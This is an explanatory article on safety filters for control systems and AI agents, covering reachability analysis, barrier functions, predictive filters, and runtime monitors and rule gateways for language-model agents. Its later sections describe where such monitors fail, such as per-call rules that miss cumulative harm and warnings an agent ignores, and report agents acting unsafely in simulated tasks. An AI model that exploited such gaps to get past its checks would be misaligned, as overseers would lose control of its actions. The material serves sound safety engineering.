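For a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², the value is x − v²/10, where x is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in m/s. At 20 m/s and a distance of 50 metres, the value is 10, so the car can stop with 10 metres to spare. At 35 metres, it is −5, so a crash is certain. If a wet road may reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the worst-case value becomes x − v²/8, which is 0 at 50 metres and leaves no margin.

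The time horizon τ must also be long enough. From 35 metres, one second of full braking still leaves a gap of 17.5 metres, so with τ = 1 the value is positive even though the crash is already inevitable. At this speed, the horizon must be at least four seconds.

A filter can let the agent do anything while V is positive and take over when V reaches zero. To find V in general, engineers solve the equation

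max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g } = 0, with V(0, s) = g(s).

H is the fastest rate at which the controller can increase V against the worst disturbance:

H = max_u min_d ∇V · f(s, u, d),

where f describes how the state changes. The second term in the equation ensures that the value never exceeds the present distance. If the car brakes at rate u, its gap changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate −u, so V changes at the rate −v + v·u/5. This is highest at u = 5, where it is zero. Full braking therefore preserves the remaining margin, and any weaker braking reduces it.

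Standard solvers compute V at every point of a grid. With 101 points per variable and 8 bytes per point, storing V takes about 8 megabytes for three variables, 84 gigabytes for five and 8.5 terabytes for six. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five variables. It reports that researchers had reached seven with very coarse grids, but numerical errors accumulated quickly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit of four.

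Some larger problems can be reduced to an equivalent problem with fewer variables, though most cannot. Two aircraft flying at the same height have six variables between them, but only their relative position and heading affect whether they collide, so three variables are enough.

### What neural networks gain and lose

DeepReach represents V with a neural network instead of a grid. Its training needs no examples of correct values. Each training step samples 65,000 states and adjusts the network to reduce its error in satisfying the equation for V. Training starts at τ = 0, where V is known to equal g, and gradually extends to longer horizons.

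Training time grew slowly with the number of variables, from 16 hours for three to 17 for six, 20 for nine and 25 for ten. In the nine-variable problem, two aircraft must avoid a pursuer and each other. The network found positions from which the pursuer could force the two to collide, although either one alone could have escaped. Considering one pair at a time misses these positions, just as treating Pac-Man's ghosts separately can miss a trap.

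DeepReach loses the safety guarantee. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult. In the three-variable aircraft problem, which has a nearly exact solution for comparison, the network misclassified a volume equal to 0.43 per cent of the unsafe region. Larger problems often have no known solution, and *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) notes that the error is then often difficult to quantify.

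Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, identify a further problem. DeepReach's training penalises values that are too high and too low equally, but only values that are too high can lead to a crash. Their method, ConDR, pushes the network towards slightly low values. It trains for

∂V/∂τ − H ≤ −ε

instead of aiming for zero, and constructs the network so that V can never exceed g. They prove that the exact solution to this modified problem lies below the true value by at most ετ. With their usual margin of 0.02 and a horizon of 1, it is at most 0.02 too low, compared with a collision radius of 0.25.

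The next table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision. In the first four rows, every run started from a state where a collision was avoidable.

| System | Number of variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, simple pursuer | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two aircraft, learned pursuer | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, simple pursuer | 6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
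| Two aircraft, learned pursuer | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Drone | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions throughout, usually without intervening noticeably more often. But collisions returned when the same contest between two aircraft was described with six variables instead of three, even though ConDR classified only 0.06 per cent of unsafe states as safe in the six-variable version. A low error rate over the whole state space is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a filtered agent may spend much of its time near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where small errors matter most. Some of the collisions in the last two rows may have been unavoidable.

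The comparison may understate what DeepReach can do. Givens and colleagues trained the networks for the aircraft problems for 15,000 epochs, whereas Bansal and Tomlin used 110,000 iterations. Engineers can also make DeepReach safer by having the filter intervene earlier, while V is still slightly positive. In the three-variable problem this eliminated collisions too, but it took 60 to 80 per cent more interventions than ConDR.

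Other researchers have tried to improve the training. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes several such methods, including MADR, which guides the network with simulated trajectories. In tests by Givens and colleagues, MADR missed 2.7 per cent of the unsafe states in the three-variable problem, compared with 0.2 per cent for DeepReach. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach still has particular difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

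Engineers could restore a network's safety guarantee if they knew the largest amount by which it violates the equation. If the violation is at most δ everywhere, they can guarantee safety over a horizon of T by treating every state with V ≤ δT as unsafe. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random samples. With 99.9 per cent confidence, their bound holds for 99 per cent of the sampled region, but the violation could be larger in the remaining 1 per cent, which may include states that matter for safety.

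### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the stored table with a formula h(s), which is positive in the safe region and zero on its boundary. The filter accepts an input u only if

∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −α · h(s),

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If the inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

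The car's stopping distance supplies a suitable function, h = x − v²/10. Its rate of change is −v + v·u/5, so with α = 0.5 the condition becomes

u ≥ 5 − 2.5 · h/v.

The table applies this at 20 m/s. Negative braking means acceleration.

| Gap | h | Least permitted braking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

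If the agent selects a braking rate of 1 m/s² at 60 metres away, the filter raises it to 2.5 m/s², the nearest permitted value. A filter that takes over only when V reaches zero would let the agent keep braking at 1 m/s² until the gap is 35 metres, then apply full braking. The barrier condition intervenes earlier but more gently. A larger α would delay the intervention.

With several inputs, the filter finds the permitted combination closest to the agent's proposal by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities. The inequalities are linear if the system is control-affine, meaning its rate of change depends linearly on the inputs for any given state. The program has one variable per input and typically one inequality per barrier function. A drone with four motors and ten obstacles needs four variables and about ten inequalities, however many numbers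 describe its state. Krasowski and colleagues note that such programs can be solved in polynomial time.

The hard part is finding a valid h. Suppose an engineer tries the gap, h = x. The gap changes at the rate −v, which does not depend on the current braking, so the condition becomes v ≤ α·x. If the car is already moving faster than α·x, no input satisfies the condition.

The rule of thumb of keeping a gap of at least two seconds, which corresponds to h = x − 2v, can also fail. At 30 m/s, a gap of 60 metres is just safe by this function, but the car needs 90 metres to stop. With that gap and speed, the condition requires braking at 15 m/s², three times what the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution.

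The function therefore has to account for everything the system can still do, which is the information the Hamilton-Jacobi value contains. For the car, h and V are the same formula. Krasowski and colleagues report that constructing a barrier function for a complex robot can take time exponential in the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make it harder still. The computation at each step is small only because someone has already constructed the barrier function, by calculation or by insight into the physics.

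### Predictive filters

At every step, a predictive filter searches for a plan of L actions that satisfies all the constraints, ends in a safe terminal set, and has a first action as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. This avoids having to describe the entire safe region. The terminal set is a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, it could be all the states in which the car has stopped before reaching the lorry.

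The filter carries out only the first action of each plan and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set. If the model is correct and the filter finds a plan at the start, the system therefore always has a safe path to the terminal set.

The terminal set is essential because a short plan can look safe while leading to a crash. Suppose the car is 35 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s and the filter predicts only two seconds ahead. After two seconds of full braking, the car is 5 metres from the lorry, so the filter predicts no collision. But the car is still travelling at 10 m/s and needs another 10 metres to stop. With the terminal set, the filter would reject this plan.

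The terminal set also determines how far ahead the filter must look. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a filter that looks only two seconds ahead finds no acceptable plan, even on an empty road. When other vehicles are moving, even a stationary car may not be safe. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to handle moving obstacles with this type of filter while preserving the safety proof.

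The planning problem grows in proportion to the length of the plan and the number of variables. For the drone in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two inputs, a 20-step plan has 160 unknowns, compared with 10^12 cells on the grid. But the filter must solve the problem during flight, and at 50 decisions a second it has 20 milliseconds for each. If the dynamics are linear, the problem can be a quadratic program. If they are nonlinear, a solver may fail to find a plan that exists. Krasowski and colleagues report that for fast systems, versions that allow for disturbances often work only with linear models.

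If the solver runs out of time, the previous plan keeps the system safe but may make it brake or turn back unnecessarily. An inaccurate model is more dangerous. Some predictive filters use Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics from data. Krasowski and colleagues point out that these filters cannot give a hard guarantee, because the true disturbance may lie outside the estimated range.

### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

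A filter can handle unsafe actions in three ways. Replacement substitutes a safe action, such as full braking or a random choice from the safe ones. Projection selects the safe action closest to the proposal, as barrier and predictive filters do. Masking limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses, as a pre-shield does.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone in a vertical plane. They used the same safe region for all three methods, with five learning algorithms and ten runs per algorithm. None of the filtered agents broke a safety rule, while the unfiltered ones still did after training. On average, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on the drone task and needed the fewest interventions.

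This result is surprising because projection changes each action less. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Small numerical errors there can also leave the optimisation without a solution. The researchers advise against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

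Masking is easy when there are only a few actions to check. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the agent's full range of actions to fit a smaller safe range. If the agent can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² but only up to 1 m/s² is safe, a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² becomes 0.67 m/s². Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car at 60 metres can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², but it is safe only if it brakes at between 2.5 and 5 m/s². The full range is centred on zero, but no part of the safe range is, so the method does not apply.

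The results also depended on how the agent learned from corrected actions. A small penalty for each correction gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Crediting the reward to the action carried out, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, helped with projection but made learning worse with replacement, perhaps because a random replacement is often an action the agent would rarely choose.

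Other comparisons give different rankings. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study in which projection outperformed masking, although the masked agent had only three actions. In a later comparison on energy systems, replacing unsafe actions with those of a fixed fallback controller worked better than replacing them with random safe actions. The best method therefore seems to depend on the task and on how good the fallback is. The evidence for replacement in general is limited, since the two benchmark tasks have only two and six state variables. Krasowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their representation of the safe region becomes too computationally demanding for larger systems.

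### The cost of checking every step

Even a filter that rarely intervenes has to check every action. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024) measured this overhead for five neural network agents that steer around obstacles in two dimensions. The agents were the best of more than 250, and none collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found that each would choose an unsafe action on some inputs.

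A shield designed for continuous inputs prevented all collisions but made the agents take 31 to 40 times as long to run. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions, so most of this time went into checking actions that were already safe.

Corsi and colleagues reduce the shield's computation at run time by verifying part of the agent's behavior in advance. They divide the possible inputs into regions, prove that the agent is safe in as many of these as they can, and activate the shield only in the rest. The guarantee still covers all inputs. However, verifying a neural network is itself NP-complete, and each proof applies to only one network, so further training would require new proofs.

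## Constraint enforcement for language models and software agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this process as a CMDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. One cost measures how poorly the response serves the user, and another measures how harmful it is.

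Enforcing constraints on a language model is easier than on a robot in one respect, because the transitions are known exactly. The difficulty is the number of states. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of length n. With 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion texts of two tokens, 33 trillion of three and 10^450 of a hundred. Könighofer and colleagues consider shielding feasible for billions of states, which texts of three tokens already exceed. Since the text only grows, no state recurs, and a backward search cannot reuse its results.

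Agents that call software tools add a second difficulty, because a website or a bank responds to each action in ways that the engineer may not be able to model. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines a single action as a sequence of up to K tokens, so even the list of possible actions is too long to check. Exact shields are infeasible for both problems, so researchers work with much smaller descriptions of the situation.

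### A safety budget during text generation

InferenceGuard, a method by Ji and colleagues, tracks a remaining safety budget during text generation, as Sauté RL does in reinforcement learning. A separate cost model gives each partial response a harm score, which the method subtracts from the budget. These scores are never negative, so a disclaimer at the end cannot restore any of the budget.

The budget only shows whether the text so far is acceptable, so Ji and colleagues train a small critic network to predict whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how useful it will be. The critic takes the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget as input. During generation, the language model generates several continuations of a few tokens each, and the algorithm keeps the most promising of those that the critic predicts will stay within the budget. If none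 qualifies, the algorithm excludes the tokens already tried at those positions and samples again. The language model itself needs no retraining.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark with 3,400 test prompts. It kept 91.04 per cent of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and all of them with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. Competing methods with a Lagrangian penalty often had a reasonable average cost but exceeded the budget on individual responses.

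"Almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem that the optimal policy for the problem with the added budget stays within that budget with probability 1 if its cost is finite. The proof assigns an infinite cost to exceeding the budget, but the implementation uses a large finite penalty, a limited number of sampled continuations and a critic that can be wrong. The theorem therefore does not cover the implementation, as the results for Alpaca confirm. Even a perfect search would guarantee only a low score from the cost model, which in these experiments is another language model, so a harmful passage that this model rates as harmless does not count against the budget.

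### Small models of an agent's behaviour

For agents that act in an environment, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text with a few yes-or-no facts. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three facts give at most eight states, however much text the robot's language model has produced.

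Wang and colleagues then run the agent repeatedly and count how often it moves from one state to another. In their stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, so this transition gets a probability of about 0.17. They add 1 to the count of every transition that domain experts consider possible, so that a rare one does not get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, because the agent's behavior determines the probabilities. The model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ.

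This risk estimate reflects how the agent tends to behave, whereas a δ-shield's does not. However, a new language model or a changed prompt may alter that behavior, and the engineer then has to collect new data.

The table shows the results for simulated household tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlled the agent. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
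|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe behaviour mainly by stopping the agent from acting at all. In at least about 87 per cent of runs, the agent neither completed the task nor did anything unsafe. Warnings kept the agent far more useful, but it could ignore them, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

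Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

Under the method's theoretical error bound, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task, to estimate the probability to within 0.1 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task and say that they were testing practical usefulness, not certifying the models. However many runs the engineer collects, the estimate can still be wrong if the facts are poorly chosen, for example if the danger also depends on whether a pan contains oil and no fact records this.

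### Guardrails that learn to recover

Most guardrails for language models block outputs that look harmful. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act can be dangerous too, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their system, ReGuard, adapts Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to text. Its value function is based on outcomes in the world, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget, rather than on the wording of the output.

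No grid can cover all possible texts, so Pandya and colleagues train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate this value from a written description of the situation. ReGuard allows a proposed action if the estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes its own recovery action. It doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings, so the same guardrail can serve several agents.

In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs when it chose every steering action itself. The rate was 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a 2025 model not specially trained for the task, and 85.2 per cent for a controller that knew the exact positions. ReGuard correctly identified 99 per cent of the actions from which it could still recover, but only 56 per cent of those from which it could not. It overestimated its ability to recover, which is more dangerous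 than underestimating it.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Pairing this monitor with a separate recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor's warnings came too late. Predictive filters without a terminal set have the same weakness.

The evidence outside driving is more limited. In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without a guardrail, while the untrained Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model simulating a human driver, and the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test mainly measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

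ReGuard has no safety guarantee because its value function, like DeepReach's, is a learned approximation. It also needs a simulator that reliably detects failures. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for software agents lack such a simulator.

### Checking tool calls against rules

Commercial products take a simpler approach and check an agent's tool calls rather than the text it writes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered such checks since March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool request and allows or denies it according to rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS gives the example of a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000 and says each check takes milliseconds.

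Each request is checked against a Cedar rule on its own, without regard to earlier requests (InfoQ, 2026). An agent that mistakenly issues 100 refunds of $900 can therefore stay within a per-refund limit every time and still pay out $90,000. A cap on the total depends on earlier calls, as does a rule that requires approval before an action. AWS uses Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, for such rules (AWS, *Temporal policies*). One AWS example permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. The session history keeps track of the earlier events a rule depends on, as the safety automaton does in a classical shield.

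AWS presented Greenlight, which helps teams write and test such rules, in preview at its re:Invent 2026 conference. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the service works as follows:

1. It denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the team decides which connections to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls.
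3. Automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by formal logic, flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources that should be off limits.
4. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, and approves or rejects it.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules outside the agent's own program, where the software checks each tool call and blocks violations.

Blocking works well for prohibitions, because an agent can always obey them by doing nothing. Obligations are harder to enforce this way because they can require the agent to act. Suppose an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. It cancels a booking, and the gateway then blocks the replacement because the fare is too high. Every completed call was permitted, yet the passenger has no flight. A classical shield would have blocked the cancellation, because it works backwards from dead ends to rule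 out the actions that lead to them. A team can get the same protection from a rule that permits a cancellation only after the agent has confirmed a replacement.

Greenlight can also look for such paths before deployment. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that it examines combinations of tool calls and returns a counterexample if a combination breaks a rule. It can find the case of the stranded passenger only if the team has modeled fares and replacement bookings.

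### A proof about rules is not a bound on harm

At the launch, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that small error rates become serious over long tasks. An agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step has a 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes Garman's figure as about 35 per cent and reports his claim that Greenlight leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule.

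Even if that claim is correct, it concerns only some of the mistakes. The probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm and a rule is broken) + P(harm and every rule is kept)

Perfect enforcement prevents every mistake that breaks a stated rule but does not limit the others. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong account can then send money to it without breaking the transfer rule. If half of the agent's mistakes break a stated rule, blocking them raises the chance of a faultless run from 37 to about 61 per cent. The company would have to estimate that share from experience, because no proof supplies it.

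A risk-budget shield bounds the probability of reaching a bad state, but it needs the transition probabilities. A rule checker works without them, so it is practical for software agents but cannot calculate a risk. Bice, an AWS representative quoted in Computertrends, is more cautious than Garman. He says that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled, and he calls Greenlight one tool among several.

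### Whether harm can be specified

Every shield needs a definition of what is unsafe, but open-ended tasks rarely have one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives examples of facts that a formal rule for an agent might use: whether the user has logged in, whether personal information has been exposed, and whether spending has exceeded a budget. Software can check logins and spending from its records. Detecting exposed personal information requires a classifier, because a message about "the patient in room 12" names nobody but may still identify someone. The classifier's errors can invalidate any proof that relies on it. Misleading advice and subtly flawed computer programs are even harder to define.

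Wang and colleagues assume that domain experts define the unsafe states. Pandya and colleagues criticise human-specified criteria as brittle in new situations and use measured outcomes instead, but some outcomes, such as damage to a person's reputation, are much harder to measure than a bank balance.

Defenders of rule checking can reply that a company does not need to define harm in general. It can forbid everything by default and specify only what the agent may do: which accounts it may pay, how much it may refund, which folder it may change and which steps must come first. Software can check these conditions exactly. The check also works with any language model because it does not rely on assumptions about what the agent will propose.

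This reply is convincing when the harm would be visible in the tool call, as with an excessive payment. It is much weaker when the harm is in what a message says, because the agent can still send something false or damaging to a permitted recipient. A company could restrict its agent to approved templates, but then it could not answer unusual questions. Narrow permissions protect best in routine work, where the agent needs little freedom.

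Even a narrow rule has to match what the team meant. "No refunds above $1,000" could apply to each request, each customer or each day, which are three different rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which covers a related product that checks a model's answers, states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. Testing a draft rule on recorded calls can expose a misunderstanding if the records include a case where the three readings give different results.
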